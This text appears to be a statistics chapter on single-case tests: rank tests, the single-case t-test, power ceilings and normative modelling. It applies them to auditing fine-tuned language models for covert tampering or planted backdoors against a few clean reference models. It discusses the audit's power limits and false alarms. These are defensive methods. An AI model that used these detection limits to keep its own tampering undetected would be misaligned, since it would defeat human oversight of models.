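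Suppose the suspect is clean and the six scores are ranked from highest to lowest. Given the scores without their labels, exchangeability makes the suspect equally likely to hold any of the six places. If it holds place h from the top, h − 1 references score higher and p = h/6. So p is at most 1/6 with probability 1/6, at most 2/6 with probability 2/6, and so on. For any threshold α, a clean suspect's p-value is therefore at most α with probability at most α. This proof assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, so clean scores can be skewed, form two clusters or include an occasional failed run.

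Ties make the test more conservative, since a reference that equals the suspect's score raises p. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) includes a version of the proof that covers ties. The 1 in the numerator counts the suspect itself. Without it, a suspect that scored above every reference would get a p-value of zero, which would seem to prove tampering even though a clean suspect scores that high one time in six.

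*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula but treats low scores as suspicious. Conformal methods attach error guarantees to the output of machine-learning systems that are too complicated to analyse. In the paper, a program learns from clean data what normal observations look like and then scores new ones. The guarantee comes from ranking a new score among the scores of clean observations that the program did not train on, so it holds however the program works. An auditor could likewise use a neural network to score models, provided the network had not trained on the suspect or any of the references.

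### What the normal distribution buys

With n references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A one-sided test at 5 percent therefore needs at least 19 references, and one at 1 percent needs at least 99. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained 100 references for each watermark audit, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/101.

With five references, a rank test can never reject at the 5 percent level, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/6. The suspect in the example would get this p-value whether it scored 69 percent or 99 percent. The one-sided t-test's p-value is 0.035 for a score of 69 percent and about 0.00006 for 99 percent. For the suspicious phrase, the t-test on the differences gave a p-value of about 0.001, while the rank test again gives 1/6.

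With five references, no test can reject at the 5 percent level without assumptions about the distribution of scores. Suppose any six different scores are shuffled among the models, so that a clean suspect is equally likely to hold each one. A test that treats all references alike and rejects for even one of the six scores flags at least a sixth of clean suspects.

The t-test assumes that clean scores follow a normal distribution, even beyond the highest reference. Averaging over 10,000 prompts makes the sampling noise in a pass rate nearly normal, but it does not make the differences between training runs normal. The three Greek-reasoning models give a reason to doubt the assumption, because one run is far below the other two. An auditor who reports 0.035 should therefore say that it depends on normality, and it seems sensible to report the 1/6 as well.

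### Flagging anything above the highest clean score

A common rule flags any model that scores higher than all the clean reference models. This is a rank test with a threshold of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of clean models used to set the limit. On average, it flags one in six clean models when k is five and half of them when k is one. Khilar sets limits on weights this way, including one based on a single held-out clean model.

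The one-in-six rate is an average over all the sets of five references that the auditor might have obtained, but the auditor has only one set. If the highest score in that set is low, the rule will flag many clean models for as long as the auditor keeps using it.

Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the realised false-positive rate for continuous scores and independent references. For this rule, it is Beta(1, k). Let t be the score that a share r of clean models exceed. The realised rate is above r only if all k references fall below t, which happens with probability (1 − r)^k. With five references and r = 0.37, this is 0.63⁵, or about 0.10. About one in ten sets of five references therefore gives a rule that flags more than 37 percent of clean models. The median rate across such sets is 13 percent.

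| Clean models setting the limit | Average false-positive rate | Rate that one set in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 17% | 37% |
| 10 | 9% | 21% |
| 19 | 5% | 11% |
| 45 | 2% | 5% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 230 | 0.4% | 1% |

With 19 references, the rule flags 5 percent of clean models on average over reference sets, but the rate for a particular set can be higher. To be 90 percent sure that the rate is no more than 5 percent, the auditor needs 45 references. The t-test's 5 percent is also an average over reference sets, so switching to the t-test does not remove this problem.

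### Scoring every model by the same procedure

The proof requires exchangeable scores. Even if the models are exchangeable, their scores may not be if the auditor calculates the suspect's score differently from the references' scores.

Suppose the auditor wants a two-sided test and ranks the models by their distance from the reference mean of 63. The references' distances are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, and the suspect's is 6. But the mean is computed from the references' scores alone, so it tends to be closer to them than to a clean suspect's score. If clean scores have variance σ², the gap from the mean has variance 0.8σ² for a reference and 1.2σ² for a clean suspect. With normal scores, a clean suspect would be the farthest from the mean roughly a quarter of the time instead of a sixth.

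The usual remedy is leave-one-out scoring, which compares each reference with the mean of the other four. Each reference's gap then has variance 1.25σ², while the suspect's gap from the mean of all five still has variance 1.2σ². The variances are close but not equal, so the proof no longer applies.

*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies the same asymmetry in prediction intervals. It constructs cases in which a fit to n observations is always worse than a fit to n − 1, and the leave-one-out interval never contains the new observation. These cases are contrived, and coverage was close to the target in most of the paper's simulations. But coverage was very poor for regressions with almost as many coefficients as observations. An auditor who adjusts five references for three covariates is in roughly that position.

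The jackknife+, Barber and colleagues' repair of the jackknife, compares the new case with every leave-one-out fit instead of with one fit to all the references. It guarantees an error rate of at most twice the nominal one, and they prove that the factor of two cannot be removed without further assumptions.

Recalculating a mean takes almost no computation, so it is usually simpler for an auditor to treat each of the six models in turn as the suspect, with the other five as references. The single-case t formula gives 2.45 for the real suspect. The reference at 60 percent, compared with a group that now includes the real suspect, gets −1.58, and the other four are closer to zero. The real suspect has the largest absolute value of the six, so p is 1/6 for a two-sided test. The test uses the t values only for ranking, so the result does not depend on normality.

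*DOMIC* (2026), a method for detecting when the relationship between two quantities changes, relies on the same kind of symmetry. Its proof covers scores standardised with the mean and spread of all the curves in the comparison, but explicitly excludes the leave-one-out version.

The auditor could also build the baseline from separate clean models, but five references are too few for that. If two set the baseline, three remain for the ranking, and the smallest possible p-value rises to 1/4.

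### The largest deviation over many measures

Taking turns also works when the auditor has many measures. With 50 measures, the auditor calculates 50 t values for each model against the other five and keeps the largest absolute value. The auditor then ranks the suspect's largest value among those of the references. The comparison is fair because a clean reference has the same 50 chances to produce an extreme value.

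The Westfall-Young procedure tests many measures at once by recalculating the most extreme result over all of them for every relabelling of the data. Each relabelling keeps a model's measures together, so the test is valid however the measures are correlated. At the 5 percent level, a rank test on this maximum needs 19 references for any number of measures, compared with 999 under a Bonferroni correction for 50 measures. However, the suspect must deviate more than it would in a test of a single measure, because it has to exceed the largest chance deviation of every reference.

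*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) explains why Bonferroni loses power on correlated measures. If 50 measures consisted of five groups of ten identical ones, there would be only five distinct tests. The Westfall-Young procedure adapts to this and in effect divides the threshold by about five, whereas Bonferroni divides it by 50. A significant maximum shows that the suspect is unusual in some respect. To identify the responsible measure with the same error guarantee, the auditor needs a further condition, for example that the joint distribution of the normal measures doesn't depend on which others deviate.

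*When the Single Matters more than the Group (II)* (Scarpazza, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on brain scans. It repeatedly compared one healthy person with 100 healthy controls at every point of the brain. For each comparison, it treated each of the 101 people in turn as the single case and recorded the most extreme value anywhere in the brain. At a nominal 5 percent level, the method found a false difference in 3.6 to 6.3 percent of comparisons, depending on the collection of scans and on whether the test was for more or less grey matter. The standard test, which assumes normality, did so in 27 to 51 percent.

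The two methods differ so much partly because one side of the comparison has only one person. Scarpazza and colleagues point out that a t-test between two groups of equal size tolerates non-normal data and unequal variances quite well, but a comparison of one against many does not. An audit of a single suspect model has the same problem. Their result is evidence for using the maximum as a correction, though they had 100 controls rather than five.

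Khilar also takes a maximum over parts of the network and recalculates it on pairs of clean models. Five models form ten pairs, but the pairs share models, so they do not count as ten independent references.

### Many suspects, one reference set

An auditor who screens a public hub will probably compare every suspect with the same references. The p-values then depend on one another, because an unusually low set of reference scores makes every suspect's score look high. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between two clean suspects' p-values is 1/(n + 2) for n references, or 1/7 for five references and 1/21 for nineteen.

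Even a correlation of 1/21 matters when there are many suspects. Suppose 100 suspects are all clean and the auditor flags those that score above the highest of 19 references. The average number of false alarms is five, as intended, but there is a 16 percent chance of none and an 11 percent chance of twelve or more. If every suspect had its own 19 references, each of these probabilities would be below 1 percent.

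Dependence between the p-values can cause tests that combine them to raise too many false alarms. Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any deviating member, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that when there are many suspects and references, with three times as many suspects as references, a nominal 5 percent test raises a false alarm for 20.5 percent of clean batches. For the worst tenth of reference sets, the rate is about 72 percent or higher.

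The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid despite the dependence. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of clean models among those flagged, by requiring smaller p-values when fewer suspects look unusual. The guarantee again holds on average over reference sets. With few references, the procedure rarely flags anything. With 19 references, 100 suspects and a false discovery rate limit of 10 percent, about half the suspects must score above every reference before any are flagged. To flag just one of the 100 suspects, the auditor would need 999 references.

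### What breaks exchangeability

When a rank test rejects, that is evidence against exchangeability, which can fail for reasons other than tampering. *DOMIC* points out that a test can refute exchangeability but never certify it. The auditor therefore has to justify assuming it from how the models were made, selected and scored, rather than from the scores themselves.

A different training recipe most obviously breaks exchangeability. Two of Khilar's clean models, trained at a quarter of the references' learning rate, scored 5 and 6 percent above the detection threshold. More references from the original recipe would not have helped, since they would only have given a more precise estimate of how models from that recipe score. Testing the suspect on fewer prompts than the references also breaks exchangeability, because its score is noisier and so ranks highest or lowest too often.

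The false positive rate also depends on how the auditor chose the suspect. Suppose the auditor scores ten clean uploads and audits only the one with the highest score. It beats all five references if the highest of the fifteen exchangeable scores is among the ten uploads, which has a probability of two in three. The auditor can avoid this by selecting suspects on grounds unrelated to the score, or by treating all ten as suspects and correcting for the number of tests.

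Choosing the statistic after seeing the results is equally damaging. A clean suspect has a 97 percent chance of ranking highest on at least one of 20 independent scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the analyst to fix the test statistic before looking at the data. An auditor can still use 20 scores by fixing the list in advance and taking their maximum as the test statistic.

The damage from tuning a test on the references is easier to overlook. If an auditor keeps only the prompts that all five references pass, every reference scores 100 percent, and a new model that fails a single prompt ranks last even if it is clean. Discarding a reference because its score looks odd has a similar but milder effect. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoids such reuse in a detector that checks individual actions of AI agents for signs of a backdoor. It uses one set of clean data to learn what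 normal internal states look like, another to fit the detector's score and a third to set the alarm threshold. That study had more than a thousand recorded actions to divide. An auditor with five reference models has too few to split three ways, and should choose the prompts and the score using other models before running any of the five.

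## Simulation: false alarms and power with few controls

The single-case t-test keeps its 5 percent false-positive rate if clean scores are normally distributed. Statisticians use simulations to find out what happens when they aren't. Each run draws n + 1 random scores from a chosen distribution, treats the first n as the controls and the last as the case, and applies the test. Because the case comes from the same distribution as the controls, every rejection is a false alarm, and the share of rejections over many runs estimates the false-positive rate. To measure power, statisticians shift the case's score by a known amount before each test and count the rejections again.

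Crawford, Garthwaite and colleagues (2006), in *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies*, ran a million simulations per set-up for the z-score and the single-case t-test. They tested only for abnormally low scores, at a nominal 5 percent level. When scores are normally distributed, the false-alarm rates can be calculated without simulation. The t-test flags 5 percent of healthy cases at any sample size, while the z-score flags 10.4 percent with five controls, 7.6 percent with ten and 6.2 percent with twenty.

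They first gave the distribution heavier tails than the normal but kept it symmetric, so that extreme scores were more common on both sides. The t-test's false-positive rate rose only modestly with small and medium control groups, and fell below 5 percent with large ones. It fell because heavy tails also increase the standard deviation, which moves the limit further from the mean. For example, if clean scores follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the auditor has unlimited references, a one-sided 5 percent test flags 4.4 percent of clean models.

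In the same calculation, the t-test does worse at strict thresholds. At a nominal 0.1 percent, it flags about 0.5 percent of clean models, five times the intended rate. An auditor who corrects for 50 measures or 1,000 candidate phrases needs a threshold at least this strict, and a simulation at 5 percent is no evidence that the t-test is safe there.

Adding skew raises the false-positive rate further. When Crawford and colleagues combined heavy tails with a longer tail on the low side, the rate with small control groups reached 14.31 percent for the z-score and 9.96 percent for the t-test. The t-test's worst rate was about the same as the z-score's rate on normal scores with five controls.

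Adding controls does not remove the excess false positives. Li, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inference General Procedures for A Single-subject Test Study*, repeated one of the 2006 set-ups, in which the skew was severe but not the worst, with 50, 100, 200 and 400 controls. The t-test's false-positive rate stayed between 6.6 and 6.8 percent. Extra controls improve the estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but the auditor still sets the limit so that 5 percent of scores would fall beyond it if the distribution were normal. In this skewed distribution, more than 5 percent do.

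Li and colleagues say the 2006 study found the t-test robust, but they leave out its result for small skewed samples. They also object that the study simulated only healthy cases, and argue that a realistic simulation should mix healthy and abnormal ones. That objection seems mistaken for false alarms, because the false-positive rate is calculated only from healthy cases and adding abnormal ones cannot change it.

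Their more useful point is that an auditor needs to know which side the long tail is on, not just that the scores are skewed, to tell whether the t-test is too strict or too lenient. In one of their examples, the long tail is on the high side. The lowest 5 percent of scores lie below −0.18, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts that limit at −0.62, which healthy scores almost never reach. A test for low scores therefore raises almost no false alarms but misses many real deviations, while a test for high scores raises too many false alarms.

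### Scores near 0 or 100 percent

Many of the scores an auditor cares about are skewed because they bunch near one end of the scale. Clean models may refuse nearly all dangerous requests, for example, or almost never produce a certain phrase, so their scores can vary much in only one direction.

Clinicians have the same problem with easy tasks. In *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, histograms of most measures looked roughly normal, but a word-recognition test and an index of speed and accuracy were badly skewed because healthy people seldom make mistakes on such tasks. The study had about 20 controls per group, and the researchers warned of extra false alarms on the skewed measures.

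As an idealised case, suppose the failure rates of clean models follow an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are several times the average. The standard deviation equals the mean, so with unlimited references, a one-sided 5 percent test for too many failures puts the limit at 1 + 1.645 = 2.645 times the mean, and 7.1 percent of clean models exceed it. With five references, the t-test flags roughly one clean model in ten. At stricter thresholds, the false alarm rate exceeds the nominal rate by a larger factor. With unlimited references, a nominal 1 percent test flags 3.6 percent of clean models and a nominal 0.1 percent test flags 1.7 percent.

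A two-sided 5 percent test on the same scores has a false alarm rate of 5.2 percent, but it is this close to 5 percent only by accident. The lower limit is below zero, so the test can never flag a model for failing too rarely, and all of its false alarms are models with many failures.

### Transformations

The standard remedy is to transform the scores so they look more normally distributed, and then run the t-test. For a pass rate p, the usual choice is the logit, ln[p/(1 − p)], which stretches both ends of the scale. On the logit scale, 99 and 99.9 percent are about as far apart as 50 and 91 percent.

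Transforming skewed scores can reduce false positives. Li and colleagues applied a different transformation, the inverse hyperbolic sine, before using Crawford and Garthwaite's Bayesian version of the test. The false-positive rate fell from 6.6–6.8 percent to 5.4–5.7 percent. Their own method, which fits a skewed Student's t distribution to the controls, did slightly better, at 5.2–5.4 percent. But that distribution has four parameters, which five reference models could hardly constrain. The smallest control group in their simulations had 50 people.

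The choice of scale hardly matters in the running example because the scores lie well away from both ends of their range. Switching to the logit scale lowers the suspect's two-sided p-value from 0.070 to 0.064.

Suppose instead that five references refuse 98, 99, 99.4, 99.7 and 99.9 percent of dangerous requests, and a suspect refuses 96 percent. On the raw scale, t is −3.9 and the two-sided p-value is 0.018. On the logit scale, t is −1.6 and the p-value is 0.18. The test would therefore flag the suspect only on the raw scale.

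Five scores are too few to show which scale is right. Checking for references more than two sample standard deviations from the mean does not help, because every set of five passes, whatever the distribution. An outlier also inflates the standard deviation, so none of the five scores can lie more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from their mean.

The logit is also infinite at 0 and 100 percent, so analysts usually add half a count to the passes and to the failures. A model with no failures then gets a transformed score of 9.9 on 10,000 prompts but 7.6 on 1,000, so the result depends partly on the number of prompts. If all five references score exactly 100 percent, their standard deviation is zero on either scale and the t-test cannot be computed.

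It is better to avoid the problem when designing the battery, by choosing prompts hard enough that clean models score somewhere in the middle. If that isn't possible, the auditor should choose the transformation using other models of the same kind and fix it before scoring the suspect, because choosing between 0.018 and 0.18 afterwards would let the auditor decide the verdict.

### Three t-tests on patients with known abnormalities

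Real data can test these methods only if we already know at least some of the right answers. The main patients in *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data* were ten people with rare disorders in which certain places on the genome lack their normal chemical marks. Earlier laboratory tests had identified some of the affected places in each patient, so a working method should find at least those.

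When each patient was compared with 50 controls, Crawford and Howell's test and Weisberg's test for outliers both found the main site of the disease in every patient. The ordinary one-sample t-test also found real sites, but with many more false ones.

Theory predicts this failure, and predicts that it gets worse as the controls increase. With normal scores and a two-sided 5 percent threshold, the one-sample test's false-positive rate rises from 32 percent with five controls to 78 percent with 50. In the paper's own worked example, a patient lies one standard deviation below the mean of ten controls. Crawford and Howell's test gives a p-value of 0.37 and the one-sample test gives 0.012. (The paper labels both as one-tailed, but they are two-tailed.)

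Weisberg's test and Crawford and Howell's are the same test. Weisberg's formula has √[n/(n − 1)] where Crawford and Howell's has √[(n + 1)/n], and these are equal if Weisberg's n includes the patient. In the paper's example, the researchers instead set n to the number of controls, which also leaves one fewer degree of freedom. They got slightly larger p-values from Weisberg's test and counted this in favour of Crawford and Howell's.

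The researchers then varied the number of controls. With 5, they found none of the main disease sites in the patients with Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome, one of the two disorders. With 10 they found most of the known regions, and with 20 they found all of them. Using 30, 40 or 50 controls added little.

Small control groups also made the estimated size of the deviations unreliable. At the main site in one patient, the estimate was 24.7 standard deviations with five controls (95 percent interval 8.5 to 41.2), 21.3 with twenty and 13.9 with forty. Part of the decline may be chance, since the controls changed, but dividing by a sample standard deviation also exaggerates the deviation, on average by 25 percent with five normally distributed controls and by 4 percent with twenty.

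To check stability, the researchers compared one patient with two separate groups of 50 controls. The first comparison identified 205 sites and the second 184, with 170 in common. That is good agreement, but it is little evidence of how closely the results would match with two different groups of five controls.

The study is stronger evidence about misses than about false alarms. Nobody knew the true state of most of the roughly 475,000 sites, so some of the extra findings may have been real. The researchers also required three neighbouring sites, each with a p-value below 0.05, instead of relying on single sites. They had first tried the threshold of one in ten million from their earlier work on groups of patients, but it missed known abnormalities.

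### Why power has a ceiling

In most experiments, a researcher who wants more power collects more data. With a single case, this soon stops helping. Rittmo and McIntosh give the power of a one-sided single-case t-test as

power = P(T > t*)

where t* is the critical value of Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom. T follows the non-central t distribution with the same degrees of freedom and a shift of δ√[n/(n + 1)]. Here δ is the size of the deviation in true standard deviations.

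In the worked example, a patient is expected to score 70 on a test, two standard deviations below the healthy average of 100 (the standard deviation is 15). With 16 controls, the power to detect this difference is 58 percent. Beyond 15 controls, each additional one adds less than half a percentage point of power.

The limit comes from random variation in training. Suppose an auditor has unlimited references and knows the clean mean and standard deviation exactly. A one-sided 5 percent test flags any score more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that tampering raises the suspect's score by two standard deviations. Because of its seed and other accidents of training, the suspect might have scored half a standard deviation below the mean without tampering. Its score would then be only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean after tampering, and it would pass. The auditor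 catches the tampering only if the suspect's original score would have been above a cutoff 0.355 standard deviations below the mean, as it is for 64 percent of clean models.

With more reference models, the auditor learns more about how clean models score in general, but still doesn't know what this particular model would have scored if nobody had tampered with it.

The table gives the power to detect tampering that shifts the score by two, three or five standard deviations, assuming normally distributed scores and a 5 percent threshold.

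| References | One-sided, 2 SD | One-sided, 3 SD | One-sided, 5 SD | Two-sided, 2 SD | Two-sided, 3 SD | Two-sided, 5 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 73% | 98% | 29% | 55% | 92% |
| 10 | 55% | 84% | 99.7% | 40% | 72% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 59% | 88% | 99.9% | 46% | 79% | 99.6% |
| Unlimited | 64% | 91% | over 99.9% | 52% | 85% | 99.9% |

If the true standard deviation in the running example is 2.24 points, a two-sided test with five references would miss covert tuning that moved the pass rate by two standard deviations, about 4.5 points, 71 percent of the time. It would miss an 11-point change 8 percent of the time. So if the test doesn't flag a model, that is decent evidence against a very large change in the score but weak evidence against a moderate one.

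Clinical researchers now account for this limit when they design studies. *Assessment of visually guided reaching in prodromal Alzheimer’s disease*, a study protocol, uses 24 controls because that gives close to the maximum power, and states that high power is achievable only if the deficit is very large.

Extra references raise the power more at stricter thresholds. For a shift of five standard deviations and a two-sided 1 percent test, the power is 57 percent with five references and 97 percent with twenty. Adding more references can raise it to at most 99 percent.

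Low power also inflates the deviations that a test detects. With five references and a two-sided 5 percent test, a model is flagged only if its score is at least 3.04 sample standard deviations from the reference mean. If tampering moved the score by two sample standard deviations, the measured deviation of every model the auditor catches will be at least 1.5 times as large as the shift that tampering caused.

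The ceiling depends on the shift in standard deviations, so raising it requires a score that varies less among clean models or that the tampering moves further. The difference test for a suspicious phrase provides such a score. In the running example, it turns a 3-point drop into a shift of about nine standard deviations. Adjusting for known characteristics of the models can help in the same way.

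Testing the suspect again helps less. *Maximising the power of comparing single cases* (2007) used simulations to show that retesting a patient raises the power of the t-test, since a person's score varies from day to day. Retesting a language model means running more prompts, which reduces only evaluation noise, and that noise is already a tiny part of the variance in the running example. The rest of the variance comes from training, and the auditor has only one training run of the suspect.

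Testing several suspects from the same maker together could increase power. If somebody tampered with four models in the same way, in separate training runs, the average of their scores would have half the standard deviation of a single score. With unlimited references, the power of a two-sided test to detect a two-SD shift would rise from 52 to 98 percent.

### The shape of real clean scores

All these figures assume a distribution of clean scores that the programmer chose, and more repetitions cannot show whether fine-tuned models follow it. Real false alarm rates may therefore differ from the simulated ones. In Scarpazza and colleagues' brain scans, for example, the standard test raised false alarms on healthy people far more often than its nominal 5 percent.

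A smooth skewed curve may also be a poor description of how language models vary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's one low-scoring run, for example, may have been an occasional failure. If one clean run in ten fails and scores far below the rest, five references will contain no failed run 59 percent of the time. In those audits, the test flags a clean suspect that is itself a failed run, and the overall false-positive rate of a two-sided 5 percent test is about 9 percent.

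In the other 41 percent of audits, the test loses nearly all its power. If one reference lies D points below four others that are almost equal, the standard deviation is 0.45D, and a suspect must lie 1.36D from the mean to be flagged, which is further out than the failed run. No transformation fixes this, because the scores form two groups.

The false-positive rate can be measured directly by training many clean models, testing each one as the suspect against five others, and counting how often the test flags one. Measuring a 5 percent rate to within two percentage points takes about 450 comparisons, even if they are independent. The 100 clean models in *Radioactive Feedback*, a large number for this field, would give a margin of about four points at best.

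## Observation of people: normal ranges that depend on known characteristics

Medical researchers can measure thousands of healthy people, whereas an auditor rarely has more than a handful of clean models. Even with that much data, a single normal range for everyone would be of little use, because a height of 110 centimetres is average for a boy of five but very short for a boy of nine. Growth charts therefore give a separate range for each age. *Charting brain growth and aging at high spatial precision* notes that doctors have used them for more than a century.

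Normative modelling does the same for measurements that depend on several characteristics at once. For example, brain researchers measure the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in many healthy people. They fit an equation that predicts the average and spread of thickness from age, sex and scanner, then compare each new person with the range predicted for their age, sex and scanner. *Evidence for embracing normative modeling*, by Rutherford, Barkema and colleagues, uses freely available models of this kind, which were fitted to about 58,000 people and also account for image quality.

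The result for each person is a deviation score. Dinga and van Wingerden, in *Propagating uncertainity in normative models*, define it as

z = (y − ŷ) / √(τ² + ε²)

Here y is the person's measurement and ŷ is the value predicted for a healthy person with the same characteristics. The between-individual variance, τ², measures how much healthy people with those characteristics truly differ. The measurement variance, ε², measures how much repeated measurements of the same person vary.

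### How many people a normal range needs

For years, researchers built normative models without an established minimum sample size. Most earlier reference samples had between 145 and 870 people, according to *Normative modelling of brain morphometry across the lifespan with CentileBrain*.

Elleaume, Hebling Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*, fitted models of 167 brain regions to samples of between 5 and 692 healthy people. They drew ten samples of each size and checked the predictions on other healthy people. Samples of five gave unstable results. Increasing the sample from 10 people to 50 brought 70 to 80 percent of the total improvement, and increasing it beyond 200 or 300 brought little more.

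The number of reference people needed also depends on the purpose. With all 692 people as the reference, the left amygdala was flagged as abnormally small in 28 percent of patients with Alzheimer's disease. In one example run with 25 reference people, it was flagged in none of the patients, and in another with 50, it was flagged in 41 percent. But a classifier that used the deviation scores to tell patients from healthy people was as accurate with about 15 reference people as with 692. The classifier only needed scores that separated the two groups, whereas flagging individuals requires an accurate estimate of where the normal range ends. The classifier was also trained on known patients, and an auditor seldom has known examples of the tampering they are looking for.

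A large sample from elsewhere can make up for a small local one. Elleaume and colleagues fitted models to 42,747 people from the UK Biobank, a British health study, and recalibrated them for a smaller local dataset. Recalibrating with about 50 local people matched the fit of a model built only from 200 local people. The two kinds of model still disagreed about individuals, even when both used all 692 local people. The recalibrated model flagged the left hippocampus in 17 percent of patients, and the purely local one flagged it in 31 percent.

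*Brain morphology normative modelling platform for abnormality and centile estimation* describes Brain MoNoCle, an online tool that always uses healthy people from the new site, the local controls, to adjust the average. It estimates the standard deviation from them only if there are at least 30, which gives a 95 percent chance of coming within 25 percent of the true value. With five normally distributed scores, that chance would be only 51 percent. If there are fewer than 30 controls, the tool instead uses the average standard deviation of the sites in its reference data.

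An auditor could borrow a standard deviation from earlier fine-tunes in the same way. If earlier work had established it as 2.24 points in the running example, the auditor could use the normal distribution instead of Student's t, and the suspect's two-sided p-value would fall from 0.07 to 0.014. But the borrowed figure could be wrong for the suspect's recipe. If the true standard deviation were twice as large, a nominal 5 percent test would flag a third of clean models. Standard deviations can differ between recipes by much more than a factor of two, as they did for the two recipes in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*.

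### False deviations from a new scanner

Recalibration is necessary because different scanners give different measurements. Elleaume and colleagues found that the cortex looked thicker in the UK Biobank scans than in their two other datasets at every age. If a new scanner makes every cortex look thinner and nobody corrects for it, healthy people will seem to have lost brain tissue.

Alyas, Horsley and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Modelling in Neuroimaging*, recalibrated a ready-made model twice for a group of epilepsy patients, once with 30 controls from the patients' own scanner and once with 30 from another scanner that used a different protocol. They then calculated how far the patients differed from the controls in each brain region. The two sets of results were uncorrelated (r = −0.09).

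Controls of the wrong age or sex did much less harm, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between matched and mismatched versions. The ready-made model in this method already accounts for age and sex, so the local controls are needed only to show the effect of the scanner.

Elleaume and colleagues found more reason for concern about age. When they fitted models from scratch to mostly younger people, the models flagged too many older people, and larger samples did not fully remove the bias. The age mix of the local controls also affected which people the recalibrated UK Biobank models flagged. Alyas and colleagues mainly compared average differences between patients and controls, which can stay similar even when individuals cross a threshold, so the result from Elleaume and colleagues is the safer guide for judging one individual.

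Researchers can check a calibration by counting how many healthy people it flags. *Normative Modeling of Static and Dynamic Functional Connectivity* did this at each site with a threshold that should flag 10 percent. After correction for multiple tests, the rate differed significantly from 10 percent for only one measure in one dataset. But a small site can pass this check even if its calibration is wrong. If a site has 20 healthy people and a true rate of 20 percent, the test misses the problem 63 percent of the time, even without the correction. With five healthy people, the result is significant only if at least three are flagged.

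### Choosing the reference class

Researchers usually adjust for age, sex and scanner, partly because most studies record them. But everyone also belongs to groups defined by other characteristics, and each group could have a different normal range. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem. *From early to contemporary normative modeling* recommends a reference group that resembles the people the model will be applied to, since each deviation is defined relative to that group.

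Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024), in *To which reference class do you belong?*, studied how the choice of reference class affects who looks abnormal. They measured cortical thickness in 148 brain regions, using one dataset of young adults and another from the UK Biobank. For each dataset, they fitted two normative models to the same people, one with self-reported race as a covariate and one without. The training groups were 93 and 99.6 percent White, and the test groups were much more mixed. They made the training groups mostly White because they suspected that existing reference samples were too. They also tested an existing model fitted to about 58,000 people whose race was unknown.

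The table gives the share of brain regions in which the average deviation score differed significantly between groups.

| Groups compared | Ready-made model | Race left out | Race included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults, White and Asian | 40% | 49% | 9% |
| Young adults, White and Black | 55% | 51% | 5% |
| UK Biobank, White and Asian | 17% | 25% | 19% |
| UK Biobank, White and Black | 45% | 37% | 7% |

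The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because those models had the same training and test groups. Without race in the model, Black and Asian participants' scores were below zero in much of the brain, which a clinician could have mistaken for a sign of disease. Including race removed most of the differences in three of the four comparisons. It helped least for Asian participants in the UK Biobank, probably because only about 60 of the 29,553 people in that training group were Asian.

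Even where the adjustment seemed to work, a classifier could still identify a person's race from the pattern of deviation scores across the brain. Its average AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for the young adults and 0.77 for the UK Biobank. The covariate shifts a group's average in each region, but it doesn't correct differences in spread or in how the regions vary together. Rutherford and colleagues stress that race is a social category related to people's environment, and they warn against interpreting these differences as biological.

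Adjusting for more covariates can also hide what the researcher is looking for. *Understanding individual neurodegenerative progression in Parkinson's disease through normative modelling* gives the example of socioeconomic status, which is often associated with psychiatric disorders. Adjusting for it can remove differences in brain development that are part of the disorder. Similarly, if an attacker trained a model for longer to plant a backdoor, adjusting for the number of training steps could remove some of the evidence of the backdoor.

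An alternative to adjustment is matching, which compares the individual only with similar controls. Kannan and Tree (2026), in *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, ran single-case t-tests on 36 people with a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces. The task measured how readily they associated faces with personality traits, and healthy people's scores depended modestly on age. They compared each person with all 180 controls and then only with controls of a similar age, and reached the same conclusions both times. But nobody fell below the normal range in either comparison, so the study is weak evidence about borderline cases.

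### Measurement noise

Researchers often leave the measurement variance ε² out of the deviation score. Dinga and van Wingerden include it by using a model with two levels:

yᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ

μᵢ = μ + ηᵢ

For language models, yᵢ is the pass rate the auditor observes for model i, and μᵢ is the rate the model would have on unlimited prompts. The error eᵢ has variance ε², which can differ between models. At the second level, μ is the average true rate of clean models, and ηᵢ is model i's true rate minus μ, with variance τ².

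In Dinga and van Wingerden's simulations, ignoring measurement error made the normal range too wide, and including it made it easier to tell outliers from normal cases. They describe these results as preliminary and give no figures, but the first follows mathematically. The variance of the observed scores is τ² + ε², so an analyst who treats this sum as τ² overestimates how much individuals differ.

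In the running example, the five pass rates have a variance of 5. With 10,000 prompts, sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.48 points, so it accounts for only 0.23 of that variance, which leaves 4.77 for τ².

With 100 prompts, the sampling standard deviation is ten times as large, at 4.8 points. The observed scores would then have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, and 83 percent of their variance would be measurement noise. The two-level model can't reliably correct for this much noise with only five references. In about half of all sets of five, the observed variance would be smaller than the expected sampling variance, so subtracting one from the other would give a negative estimate of τ².

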